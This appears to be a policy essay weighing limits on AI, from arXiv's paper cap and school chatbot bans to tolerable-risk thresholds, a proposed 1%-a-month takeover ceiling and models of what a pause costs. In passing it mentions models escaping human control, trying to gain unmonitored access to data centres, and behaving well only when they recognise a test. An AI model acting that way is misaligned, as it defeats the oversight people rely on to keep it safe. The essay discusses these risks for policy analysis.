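Economists say much the same about traffic and pollution, and the argument fits arXiv well. The 40,363 papers of September 2026 generated almost 9,000 requests for help from staff and moderators, or about 22 for every 100 papers. An author who submits two extra papers adds less than half a request, which nobody would notice, and gains two publications. But arXiv received almost 20,000 more papers that month than two years earlier. If those papers generated requests at the average rate, they added about 4,400 that month. An author who held back to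 spare the moderators would save them a few minutes and fall behind colleagues who didn't.

Even here, the argument supports some kind of limit, but not necessarily a cap. arXiv could charge a fee, recruit more moderators or check less. The benefits of extra papers also add up, and some of those 20,000 were presumably good. Avasthi (2026), a biologist, accepts that the moderators are under pressure but objects that the cap makes the amount of science on the record depend on their spare time. A researcher with AI tools can now get from a question to a result in days. The cap forces a researcher with five good papers to hold back three without stopping anyone from posting a single bad one.

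In schools the argument works differently, because the person harmed is often the one using the tool. Having a chatbot write one essay loses a pupil an afternoon's practice, but a pupil who does this for six years may never learn to write. An adult could weigh that risk, but few people would leave the decision to a nine-year-old. Older pupils also compete for marks, so one who writes every essay alone may look worse than classmates who don't. This is closer to arXiv's problem, and here a rule for the whole class would help even pupils who understand the danger.

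The argument does not apply to nudification or to toys that tell children where to find knives. A single use of either can do serious harm, so a government does not have to show that harm accumulates over many uses before it acts.

### Limiting the harm instead of the tool

If the problem is bad papers or cheating, arXiv could reject the papers and schools could punish the cheating. Such rules leave honest users alone and would still work if people found a way to cheat without AI.

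arXiv tried this before it introduced the cap. Authors who submit unchecked chatbot output risk a year's suspension, and CERN Courier (2026) gives examples of what counts as proof: references to papers that do not exist, or a note left in by the model telling the author to fill in the real numbers. Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026) quoted a critic in May who doubted that arXiv's staff could enforce such rules on so many papers. By September, submissions had reached a record.

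A rule against invented references also does nothing about thin papers. 闻乐 describes one kind that arXiv complained about, "salami papers", which authors produce by splitting one study into several papers. Each paper may be accurate and have real references. A moderator who reads only one can't tell that it should have been a quarter of a longer paper, and only the monthly totals show how many there are. Teachers have a similar difficulty, because they can't tell from one polished essay whether the pupil could have written it alone.

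This is a good reply where somebody measures the total. arXiv does, and its figures show a real burden on moderators. The evidence on schools is still mixed, so New York City's moratorium is partly an attempt to find out more. The city's study may not give a clear answer, because pupils can use chatbots at home and the high-school trials involve older children and different tools.

Toys are a better case for rules that target the harm, because a laboratory can test what a talking bear says about matches before any child uses it. If California writes a decent safety test within four years, it will no longer need the moratorium. AI prompted arXiv's cap, but the cap does not restrict AI use. Authors may use AI to help with their research, and the two-paper limit applies even to those who write every word themselves.

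### Does using AI mean consenting to it?

Widespread use of AI is not enough to show that people consent to it. People who oppose these limits often argue that nobody is forced to open a chatbot, so the millions who do seem to have accepted AI, and a limit would override their choice. But consent normally requires that people know roughly what they are agreeing to and can refuse without serious disadvantage. It also covers only what they agreed to, so asking a chatbot for a recipe does not mean approving the building of superintelligence.

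Suppose an insurance company tells its claims staff to draft letters with a chatbot and counts how many letters each person finishes. One employee dislikes the tool and thinks it makes the letters worse, but uses it all day because refusing could mean losing the job. In the company's statistics, this person looks the same as someone who uses the tool enthusiastically.

The company could fairly answer that employers have always chosen the tools, and that nobody asks staff to consent to spreadsheets. It may therefore be entitled to require the chatbot, within the limits of employment law, whether or not its staff approve, but their using it would not show that they do. California is already dealing with some of this through employment law, and the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) announced new worker protections on 30 September.

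The claim is weaker still for people who never use AI. A company may have trained an image generator on an illustrator's drawings. A family may share its water supply with a new data centre next door. A woman can appear in a fake nude without ever having opened the app that made it, and arXiv's volunteers must handle chatbot-written papers even if they avoid chatbots themselves. The University of Ottawa guide lists several such harms, including carbon emissions and breaches of copyright and privacy.

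Other people's use of AI does not show that any of these people agreed to it. Someone therefore has to justify the harm to them in another way, through compensation, rules or a public decision in which they have a say. This does not give each of them a veto, since no town could build a road if every resident had one.

Widespread use shows that many people find AI useful and would lose something if a moratorium took it away, but surveys are a better guide to what they approve of. The Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) reports a June 2025 poll of 5,023 American adults. About three-quarters were willing to let AI help them at least a little with everyday activities, but most also wanted more control over the part it plays in their lives. Around three-quarters accepted a role for AI in forecasting the weather, and two-thirds in developing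 medicines. But about three-quarters wanted it to have no role in advising people about their faith, and two-thirds wanted none in judging whether two people could fall in love.

Teenagers make similar distinctions about schoolwork. When Pew surveyed 1,391 Americans aged 13 to 17 in the autumn of 2024, 54% thought it acceptable to use ChatGPT to research a new topic, 29% to solve maths problems and 18% to write essays. A school that wanted to follow their judgement would restrict some uses of ChatGPT rather than ban it, but a teacher supervising thirty laptops may find a total ban easier to enforce.

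## How much risk of catastrophe is tolerable

A city can set limits on classroom chatbots by trial and error, because it can change a bad policy a year later. After a catastrophe that killed everyone, nobody would be left to change the policy, so a government that fears one has to decide in advance how much risk people should tolerate. The obvious place to look for a figure is in industries that could already kill many people at once.

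### Tolerable and acceptable risk

Britain needed such a figure for nuclear power. In 1986 Frank Layfield, who had led a public inquiry into a planned reactor at Sizewell, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the country's industrial safety regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE did so in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which it revised in 1992.

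HSE calls a risk acceptable if people are prepared to take it more or less as it is. It calls a risk tolerable if people will live with it for some benefit, as long as somebody controls it properly and keeps trying to reduce it. Most people give no thought to the chance of electrocution at home. They may put up with a chemical works nearby because it brings jobs, but they expect inspectors to visit it.

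Above a certain level, HSE rules a risk out altogether. Below a much lower level, it asks for no further spending on safety. In between, operators must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until any further reduction would cost far more than it was worth. HSE's levels are annual chances of death for one person, and its comparisons are with British life around 1992:

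| Chance of death in a year | What HSE uses it for | Similar to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | The most it would tolerate for workers | The riskiest jobs in mining |
| 1 in 10,000 | The most it would tolerate for a member of the public near any large plant | Dying in a traffic accident |
| 1 in 100,000 | The benchmark for the public near a new nuclear station | Dying at work in the safest industries |
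| 1 in 1,000,000 | Broadly acceptable | Electrocution at home |

Accidents that kill many people at once have a separate limit. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) classes the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a single industrial site as intolerable if its chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE based this limit on Canvey Island, a cluster of oil and chemical plants on the Thames, where ministers had judged the remaining risk just tolerable after safety improvements.

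### Risks people choose and risks others impose

Limits on risk are looser for a plant's workers than for its neighbours, who earn no wage from it. In 1969, the American engineer Chauncey Starr made the best-known attempt to measure how much this difference matters by comparing the deaths and benefits from several common activities. He assumed that society had already found roughly the right balance between risk and benefit by trial and error. He estimated that people accepted about 1,000 times more risk from activities they chose, such as skiing, than from imposed hazards with the same benefit, such as food preservatives. The risk they accepted also seemed to rise with the cube of the benefit, so an activity twice as useful could be eight times as dangerous.

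Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reanalyzed the same data and got different results. Starr's curve for imposed risks had only four points: cars, airlines, electricity and natural hazards. Natural hazards had no benefit to plot, so Starr had placed them arbitrarily. Without them, the risk rose with roughly the sixth power of the benefit, compared with a little less than the square for chosen activities. Curves this different cross, so no single ratio such as 1,000 can describe the gap between them. Otway and Cohen still thought that choice and control mattered, but they called any numerical ratio speculative.

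The psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked people directly. In *How safe is safe enough?*, 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, rated 30 activities and technologies. They generally thought current risks were too high, which casts doubt on Starr's assumption that society had already struck the right balance. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein reviewed this and later surveys in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*. They agreed with Starr that people tolerate more risk from things they find useful. But people also care whether a hazard is familiar and controllable, whether it could kill many at once, and whether those who bear the risk share the benefit. Hazards that people choose also tend to be familiar and controllable, so it is hard to know how much of Starr's gap was due to choice.

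AI poses both chosen and imposed risks. Someone who asks a chatbot for investment advice has chosen the risk of losing money. The risk that a frontier model escapes human control is imposed on everyone, whether or not they use AI. Employees of AI companies resemble the workers HSE considers, since they chose the job and are paid for it, but the risk of losing control of a model extends to people outside the company.

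The risk of catastrophe is mostly imposed, because people in countries such as Kenya or Peru would face it without a vote on what American companies may build. Americans could arguably choose the risk through their government, and HSE likewise wanted public discussion and elected institutions to settle how much nuclear risk to tolerate. The risk of catastrophe also has nearly every other feature that makes people less tolerant. A government may decide to disregard public dread, as technical experts tend to do when they judge hazards by expected deaths, but HSE's limits for the public would still be a more suitable comparison than its limit for workers.

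### Why companies measure abilities instead of risk

HSE's limits are risk thresholds, because each one states a harm and the highest likelihood allowed. Leading AI companies mostly use capability thresholds. A company might decide, for example, to add safeguards once a model can guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. This rule includes no estimate of how likely anyone is to make one.

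Testers can measure what a model can do much more easily than they can estimate the resulting harm. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, explain that past incidents are too few to provide much data, that nobody understands well why AI systems fail, and that the relevant information is split between companies and governments. Companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments know more about terrorists and weak points in public defences.

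Suppose a regulator will allow at most a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that a model leads to a major biological attack. Five groups want to carry one out, and the model raises each group's chance of success by one percentage point. The added risk is about 5%, fifty times the limit. If safeguards remove 99% of that risk, it falls to about 1 in 2,000 and the company may go ahead. But if there are fifty such groups, the risk is about 1 in 200 even with the safeguards, which is over the limit. Whether the same model is allowed therefore depends on how many groups there are, and a company has little idea of that number.

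A capability threshold avoids this calculation, but the company may set it at the wrong level. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using both kinds of threshold. A company or regulator would first state how much risk is too much, then work out which abilities would push the risk above that level, and then test models for those abilities. This would make it easier to treat different dangers alike, since a company that sets its thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons separately may accept far more risk from one than from the other. It would also stop a company from deciding how much risk is acceptable only after seeing the test results.

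At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish thresholds for intolerable risk, but they could choose to define those thresholds by model capabilities. Capability thresholds have become the most common kind, according to *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a guide from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company a score of 7% for setting a risk tolerance because the company had only implied what it would tolerate. The evaluators wanted companies to state a maximum for each kind of risk, ideally as a probability and an amount of harm.

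Many companies now assess marginal risk, the risk their model adds to some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) criticises them for choosing inconsistent baselines. If a rival already sells a model that explains how to make a nerve agent, a company can argue that its own model adds almost nothing, and the rival can argue the same. Koessler and colleagues warned in 2024 that companies could use each other's recklessness as an excuse in this way.

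### A ceiling of 1% a month

The AI Futures Project has proposed capping existential risk at 1% a month, the kind of risk threshold that companies have avoided. Several outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk over a coming period, and the government would use a weighted average of their estimates.

The group derives the 1% from an example and says it is highly uncertain about the numbers. In the example, AI has just become able to do all of a company's programming. Companies working at full speed would need another 18 months to build AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group puts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover during those months at 75%. It thinks regulation could reduce this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China.

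Three companies working for 18 months make 54 company-months. If each company-month carries a 1% risk of takeover, the chance of getting through all of them without one is 0.99^54, or about 58%. The total risk is about 42%, close to the group's 40%. Adding the monthly risks would give 54%, which is too high because an irreversible takeover can happen only once.

| Companies | Months | Risk per company each month | Total risk |
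|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 2.5% (full speed) | 75% |
| 3 | 18 | 1% | 42% |
| 3 | 30 | 1% | 60% |
| 1 | 18 | 1% | 17% |
| 3 | 18 | 0.1% | 5% |

The row for 30 months shows a weakness in the proposal. The work would take 18 months at full speed, but the ceiling is meant to slow it down. The AI Futures Project thinks that the United States could gain about a year by acting alone. If the companies used that year and each ran a 1% risk every month, the total risk would rise to 60%. Keeping it at 40% over 30 months would require a monthly ceiling of just under 0.6%. A monthly ceiling does not limit the total unless someone also limits the number of months and companies. HSE made a similar point about reactors, that the risk from the whole family of plants matters more than the risk from any one plant.

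The calculation also assumes the companies' risks are independent. If all three relied on the same flawed safety method and failed together, the total could be as low as 17%, the same as for one company. But the 1% is meant as an average over the whole period. The group expects the early months to be safer, so it would set the maximum for any single month above 1%.

The AI Futures Project admits that the figure is huge compared with limits in other industries. The US aviation regulator allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would stop an aircraft from flying on and landing safely. A month has about 730 hours, so 1% a month is roughly 14,000 times the aviation rate, for an accident that could affect all of humanity instead of one plane. At the aviation rate, three companies could work for 18 months with a total risk of about 1 in 25,000.

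HSE's limit for the public is less strict, but the proposal exceeds it too. Three companies that each ran a 1% risk of takeover a month would together create a 30% chance of takeover in a year. Even if only one takeover in a hundred killed everyone, each person's chance of dying from this cause would be about 0.3% a year, thirty times what HSE would tolerate for someone living near a chemical plant and three times what it would tolerate for a miner.

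### Why propose it, and why refuse it

The AI Futures Project based its ceiling on what it thought the United States could achieve without Chinese cooperation. It did not claim that anyone should be content with a 40% risk. Washington could tighten the ceiling if China adopted similar rules, or loosen it if China sped up.

The group also thinks that staying under 1% would be hard and would change how companies behave. A company would need plans for what to do if a training run produced a far more capable model than expected, and if it caught its models trying to gain unmonitored access to its data centres. Unlike a limit on compute, a limit on risk would give the company a reason to switch to a safer method even if that method used ten times as much computing power, because switching would lower its estimated risk.

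HSE allows normally intolerable risks in exceptional cases, such as when firefighters briefly face them to save lives. If the real alternative is a 75% chance of takeover, a policy that reduces it to 40% looks a bit like a rescue, and refusing it because 40% is outrageous would leave people worse off.

Unlike most firefighters, the companies create the danger themselves. The comparison with 75% also assumes that they will carry on whatever the government decides about the ceiling, but the government could order them to stop. HSE first asks whether a risk is too great for anyone to run, and only then how far an operator can reduce it. In its 2001 guidance, it gave two reasons for refusing an activity outright. Either nobody can find a control measure that they are confident will work, or society rejects the activity even though experts think the controls are adequate. Britain banned 2-naphthylamine,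 a chemical that causes cancer, in 1967 because it was so hard to protect workers from it. If a company thinks it has a 17% chance of losing control of its product within 18 months, its control measures are not good enough.

A critic can also refuse to weigh the risk against the benefits. HSE wanted people to tolerate a risk only if somebody was controlling it properly, and most of the people who would bear the risk from AI have never agreed to it. After a catastrophe, they could not seek compensation or vote for stricter rules. Greater benefits would normally justify a looser limit, and AI's could be very large, but it is hard to name a benefit that would make up for a 42% chance that humanity permanently loses control of its future.

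The two sides disagree mainly about whether a halt is possible. Britain's ban on 2-naphthylamine protected British workers even if other countries kept using it. An American halt would protect Americans from an accidental AI takeover originating in China only while China remained behind, which the AI Futures Project estimates would be about a year. The group prefers an international agreement, which it thinks could gain years or even decades. Someone who believes such an agreement is within reach should compare the 1% ceiling with the risk under the agreement, and will probably find the ceiling indefensible. The 75% figure is the more relevant comparison for someone who believes an agreement is out of reach.

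### Judgments without measurements

The 75%, 40% and 1% that these calculations start from are educated guesses, because there is no record of AI takeovers to count. Aviation regulators, by contrast, can study many years of flights and well-understood kinds of failure.

Nuclear regulators also have to guess. In 1988 HSE calculated the yearly chance of an uncontrolled release from a reactor at about one in a million. It then allowed for things it could not calculate and put the true figure between one in a million and one in 100,000. A tenfold error mattered little there because even the higher figure was small, but it matters a great deal with AI. Under a 1% ceiling, the total risk of takeover is 5% if the true risk is a tenth of what assessors think, and takeover is almost certain if the true risk is ten times what they think.

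Koessler and colleagues point out that companies already accept some level of risk whenever they train or release a model. Someone who approves a training run because the danger is unknowable has still judged it low enough. This is a fair reply to people who would rather proceed without estimates, but it is of limited use to a regulator. Approval implies only that the person judged the risk to be below the level at which they would have refused. An auditor cannot infer from it whether a company's risk is 0.5% or 2%, and under the proposed ceiling that difference decides whether the company may continue.

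Experience would settle the question slowly. Suppose three companies work for 18 months without a catastrophe. If each company's risk is 1% a month, the chance of this is 58%. At the full-speed rate, it is 25%. A good outcome would therefore be only about twice as likely under the ceiling as without it, so it would be weak evidence that the ceiling had worked.

Assessors can still test whether a model can break into a server, how often a monitor catches it misbehaving in staged trials, and whether a thief could copy it. They can also study near misses such as the Hugging Face attack. They have much less evidence for estimating how a more capable successor would behave, or for judging whether a model behaves well in tests only because it recognises that it is being tested. They also cannot properly account for routes to disaster that nobody has thought of.

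Even the event that risk assessors are estimating is hard to define. The AI Futures Project suggests several markers of a takeover, from a chief executive who can no longer switch off the company's data centre to the deaths of more than a billion people. Assessors who used the data-centre marker would presumably report a higher risk than those who used the billion-deaths marker, although a government could still respond after a company lost control of its data centre.

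A common technique is to split a disaster into steps and have different experts estimate the chance of each one. Koessler and colleagues suggest this for biological attacks, where a group has to think of a weapon, obtain it, produce more of it, prepare it and release it. This makes it harder for one person to choose a convenient answer, but small differences between estimates multiply. If the experts give each of the five steps a 50% chance, the estimated chance of an attack is about 3%, but if they give each step 25%, it is about 0.1%.

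Averaging the opinions of several assessors has a similar problem. If three assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.1%, 0.5% and 5%, the average is almost 1.9% and the company has to stop. If the most worried assessor is replaced by someone who agrees with the most relaxed one, the average falls to about 0.2%. Whoever chooses the assessors can therefore largely determine the result. The AI Futures Project concedes that companies would press assessors for low estimates and that a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. It also notes that METR's risk report on AI companies, one of the closest things to such an assessment so far, contains no numerical estimates of risk.

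For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues would not make a company's permission to proceed depend on a risk estimate alone. A company that crossed a risk threshold might instead have to tell its regulator or run more tests. That seems to be about as much as today's estimates can justify. They are good enough to show that 1% a month is thousands of times looser than the limits in aviation, since a tenfold error would not change that, but they are too imprecise for a regulator to enforce the difference between 1% and 2%.

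### Averaging extinction with ordinary harms

Regulators often compare dangers by multiplying the number of deaths by their probability. With about eight billion people alive, a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction comes to 80,000 expected deaths, the same as a technology that is certain to kill 80,000 people. It is unclear whether a government should treat the two alike.

One view is that each death matters equally, however many others happen at the same time. Slovic and colleagues point out that money for safety is limited, so giving extra weight to large accidents means preventing fewer deaths in small ones. Some analysts still give large accidents extra weight by raising the number of deaths to a power greater than one. With a power of 1.2, an accident that kills 1,000 people counts as much as about 4,000 separate deaths, and extinction counts almost 100 times as much as eight billion separate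 deaths.

Even this formula counts only people alive now. Extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing, and HSE found no agreed way to weigh irreversible harm to future generations against other harms. Averaging gains and losses is most useful when survivors can use the gains to offset the losses. An insurer can pay for one burnt house with the premiums from a thousand others, but after extinction nobody would be left to benefit from AI.

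Treating extinction as infinitely bad does not work either. A government that did so would have to give up every benefit of AI to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction. It would also struggle to decide anything, because stopping AI development could also risk extinction, for example if a less careful developer built the technology first or if people lacked a tool that could have stopped a pandemic.

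A more workable approach is to give extinction its own limit, which no ordinary benefit can offset, and to weigh costs and benefits only among the policies that stay below it. Regulators already keep separate limits for single deaths and for disasters, and the AI Futures Project would like several thresholds, from catastrophe up to extinction. The limit would still have to be a number that someone could check. If HSE's limit for accidents with 50 deaths became stricter in proportion to the number killed, the limit for extinction would be about one in 800 billion a year. HSE never intended its rule for such a case, and no assessor could show that an AI company met so strict a limit, so in practice it would be a ban.

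## What a delay costs, and who bears it

A limit strict enough to work as a ban would also hold back whatever good AI can do. Amodei, who wants AI companies to slow down, still expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. Opponents of a moratorium argue that people would lose money and some would die during the wait, that a rival would use the time to take the lead, and that AI would advance suddenly once the pause ended.

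### Growth that arrives later

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones builds a simple model of the choice between growth and survival. He supposes that advanced AI makes consumption per person grow at a rate g, perhaps 10% a year, and that each year of using it carries a chance δ of killing everyone. After T years, consumption has grown by a factor of e^(gT), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT).

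One more year is worthwhile as long as δ × v(c) is no more than g. Here c is consumption per person and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and yearly consumption at about $40,000, so v(c) is roughly 6. It rises as people get richer and have more to lose. Society should therefore stop using the AI at the level of consumption c* where

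v(c*) = g/δ

If g is 10% and δ is 1%, society should stop when v(c) reaches 10. How long this takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a coefficient of risk aversion. With a coefficient of 1, called log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. Society should run the AI for 40 years, until people are 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction along the way. With a coefficient of 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. Society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk has reached 4%. If δ is 2% instead of 1%, society should not start at all with either coefficient, though Jones says both values of δ are made up.

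In a second version, society takes the whole risk at once, on the day it adopts the AI. These are the highest risks worth accepting:

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Infinite wealth makes little difference in the lower rows. With a coefficient of 2, it would make a year of life only a sixth better than an average American's year today. Longer life matters much more, because the loss from extinction and the gain from medicine are both measured in years of life, so neither has to be converted into money.

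Jones compares using AI with never using it, whereas a moratorium only postpones it. But the first condition can also be used to estimate roughly when a year's wait is worthwhile. With v(c) at 6, an average American should give up a year of 10% growth if doing so lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 1.7 percentage points. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, added pauses to the model and, after correcting an error in the code, found that pausing was worthwhile in some cases.

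That lost growth is small beside the risks in the previous section, where three companies, each at the 1% monthly ceiling, together create a 30% chance of takeover in a year. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) values removing a 1% risk of death at $100,000 per person, more than the United States produces per person in a year. If the danger is anywhere near that large and waiting reduces it, lost growth alone is a weak reason not to wait, and the lives lost during a delay are a better one.

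### Lives lost while waiting

About 170,000 people die every day. For this reason, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for someone who will otherwise die of heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers only the interests of people now alive. It assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years to live. On these assumptions, launching it immediately gives people more expected years of life than never launching it, unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97%. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, that threshold would be 33%.

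Bostrom then asks how long to wait if safety research keeps reducing the danger. Let p₀ be the risk of launching today and r the rate at which the risk falls. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch and m₁ the rate after a successful one. The best wait is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or no wait at all if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. Suppose the risk falls by a tenth each year. If it starts at 5%, people should launch at once. If it starts at 20% they should wait eight months, and if it starts at 50% they should wait about nine years. When safety research achieves nothing, waiting is pointless, and when it works very fast, a short wait is enough. In a more detailed version, Bostrom usually favours a pause of months or a few years after the system exists but before its full release, when researchers can test the real thing.

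The death rate in this equation is too high for a short delay. Bostrom gets it by dividing 1 by 40 years, so 2.5% of people die in the first year of waiting. But 170,000 deaths a day is 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the world's population, because most people alive today are young enough to have decades left. At 0.8%, the best delay for a risk that starts at 20% grows from eight months to about a decade.

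*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also relies heavily on the prospect of people living 1,400 years. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, one reader objected that biotechnology might lengthen lives without superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that this would justify a longer wait but thought progress had been slow so far. Others pointed out that living people care about their children and about whether humanity has a future. Bostrom replied that he was working out what one moral view implies and would not endorse it as the whole truth.

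### If future generations count

A delay looks much less harmful to someone who cares as much about people not yet born as about people alive today. If humanity could last a million years, a one-year delay would lose it about a millionth of its future, so the delay would be worthwhile even if it lowered the chance of extinction by only a little more than one in a million. Bostrom argued similarly in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

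Jones's model seems to support the opposite conclusion. When he gives the future more weight, the acceptable risk falls towards zero if AI only makes people richer, but rises above 90% if AI also halves the death rate. This is because every later generation would live longer too, and the population would be larger. But this result also comes from comparing AI with no AI at all. A year's pause would remove one year of these benefits and leave the rest, as long as the pause ended.

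### A rival who does not stop

If only American companies stop, a rival might build the same technology with less care. The AI Futures Project puts the US lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. Chinese companies use algorithms discovered in the United States and train their models on the output of American ones, a practice called distillation, so they would have less to copy if American companies slowed down.

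A slowdown would also leave foreign governments less to steal. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from able to keep out a foreign government's hackers, so if a company races ahead, China may steal its best model soon after it is finished. If companies used a slowdown to improve their security, the United States could even end up with a larger lead.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models what the two estimates, a six-month lead and a twelve-month catch-up time, imply together. In the model, a follower advances through its own research and by copying, which closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap each month. Once the leader stops, the gap shrinks, so copying contributes less each month. A six-month lead would last only six months against a follower that did all its own research. For it to last twelve, copying must account for about 80% of the follower's progress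 at the start. That figure rises to 94% if the lead is four months and falls to 58% if it is eight. Gan took both the lead and the catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, so the model does not confirm either estimate, but it shows how heavily the twelve-month figure depends on copying.

A rival that overtakes the leader during a pause may not stay ahead. In one of Gan's simulations, the leader pauses for three years and the follower overtakes it, but the leader still reaches the final milestone first after resuming. With nobody left to copy, the follower advances at only about 13% of the leader's speed. The 13% figure depends on the same estimates, and a rival might do serious damage with even a temporary lead.

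Gan also estimates that the chance of a global catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. A one-year pause by the leader alone, spent on safety research, lowers it to 29%, close to the 27% from a joint pause. This assumes that the first country to finish somehow ends the danger from both. If it does not, even a two-year joint pause leaves the risk at 79%, because the less careful country still finishes its own system.

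*Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, by the campaign group PauseAI, accepts much of this objection. It admits that a national pause could let a worse actor develop the technology first, and could be worse than no pause. PauseAI wants a treaty instead, backed by economic sanctions and, in extreme cases, military force. It expects inspectors to find large computing clusters by tracking chip sales, and the United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan to deny chips to countries that refuse to cooperate. This is a reasonable answer if the main powers have signed the treaty, but it does not help a government deciding whether to pause alone. Military enforcement could also start a war over a danger that some of the countries involved do not believe in.

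### A jump when development resumes

Chip makers could keep improving their products during a pause. PauseAI quotes a calculation by the AI researcher Nora Belrose, who assumes that the computing power a dollar buys will keep doubling every two and a half years, as it did from 2006 to 2021. At that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much computing power after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty, and developers could use all of it as soon as the pause ended.

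Methods might accumulate more slowly, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), uses a model in which this is the main constraint, so halving the growth of computing power also halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. They note that this is open to dispute, and their model excludes the possibility that AI could rapidly improve itself through better software alone. If such self-improvement is possible, methods could accumulate even while the supply of chips stood still.

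The AI Futures Project calls the unused chips "dry tinder" and fears a very fast takeoff if an international agreement collapsed. Bostrom adds that people would have missed the chance to get used to weaker systems first. Cheating would also become easier. Gan estimates that if both countries paused but their stocks of chips kept growing, the country that was behind could catch up in 12 months if it secretly resumed at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it resumed after a year, and 5.7 months if it resumed after two years.

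A faster restart can reduce the benefits people lose to a pause. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) imagines a company that needs 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that beats top experts. Its computing power doubles every six months. If it pauses for a year at the beginning, it resumes with four times as many chips, enough to double the speed of its research. By Gan's equations, it then needs only about 11 months and finishes about five months late. People lose five months of benefits instead of 12, but they have 11 months to adapt to the new models instead of 18.

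In Gan's scenario, this pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by almost five percentage points even if the company learns nothing about safety during it, because the company spends less time with each dangerous model as it develops more capable ones. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the chance, since the company then spends the year with a more dangerous model. Gan also assumes that doubling the speed of development no more than doubles the danger of each month's advances. If hurried engineers make many more mistakes, even an early pause could increase the risk.

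PauseAI would also pause relevant improvements in hardware and methods, and would not let development resume until people knew how to build AI safely. A sudden jump would then be much less worrying. But this depends on governments choosing when the pause ends. If a treaty collapsed after ten years, it would release all the chips and methods at once, whether or not anyone had solved the safety problem.

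### Who would pay

What customers lose depends on where the idle chips go. If companies had to use all of them to serve customers, people would keep today's models, probably at lower prices, and wait longer for better ones. If the chips went to safety research, customers could lose a lot of service. Under one policy that Gan examines, they get nothing for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. Under another, they lose about half the value they would have received in the first two years, but about 4% over all five if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes.

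Investors would lose money if a pause reduced the profits they expect. Axios reports that about 40% of the stock market depends on hopes for AI and that a record third of American wealth is in those shares. Many of those losing money would be people with ordinary pensions. Bostrom also lists a recession among the ways a pause could backfire. But some of the expected profits would come from replacing paid staff, so a delay might let a translator keep a salary for another year. An electrician who builds data centres, however, might lose work.

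According to Jones, poorer people have more reason to accept risk for growth because extra consumption is worth more to them. With a risk aversion of 2, a year of 10% growth is worth a 1.7% risk to an average American and a 4% risk to someone who consumes half as much. The formula doesn't work for the poorest countries, because at a seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year, it gives a person's life no value.

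Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. He argues that people in poor countries should want superintelligence sooner because they have fewer years left to live, even though they are younger on average. Both arguments assume that the benefits would reach poor countries. In Jones's model, everyone gets the same growth, but a farmer in Malawi might wait many years for a drug that American patients could buy immediately, and would face the risk of extinction from the first day.

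### Three people and one year

Suppose that launching superintelligence today has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and that waiting a year would lower the risk to 18%. If the launch goes well, the superintelligence immediately cures all diseases. Each person wants the best chance of being alive after a successful launch.

| Person | Chance of dying during the year | Chance of success if AI launches now | Chance if it launches in a year |
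|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy 20-year-old | 0.07% | 80% | 81.9% |
| Average person in the world | 0.8% | 80% | 81.3% |
| Seriously ill patient | 10% | 80% | 73.8% |

The year's delay improves the chances of the 20-year-old and the average person but lowers the patient's by about six percentage points. A person should want to launch now if their chance of dying during the year is above 2.4%, and to wait if it is below.

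If the year's research lowered the risk to 10%, the patient's chance would rise to 81%, and all three would prefer to wait. The patient's answer also changes if cures arrive five years after the launch. Someone with only months to live would then die before the cures came, whichever date the government chose, so an early launch would only put those last months at risk.

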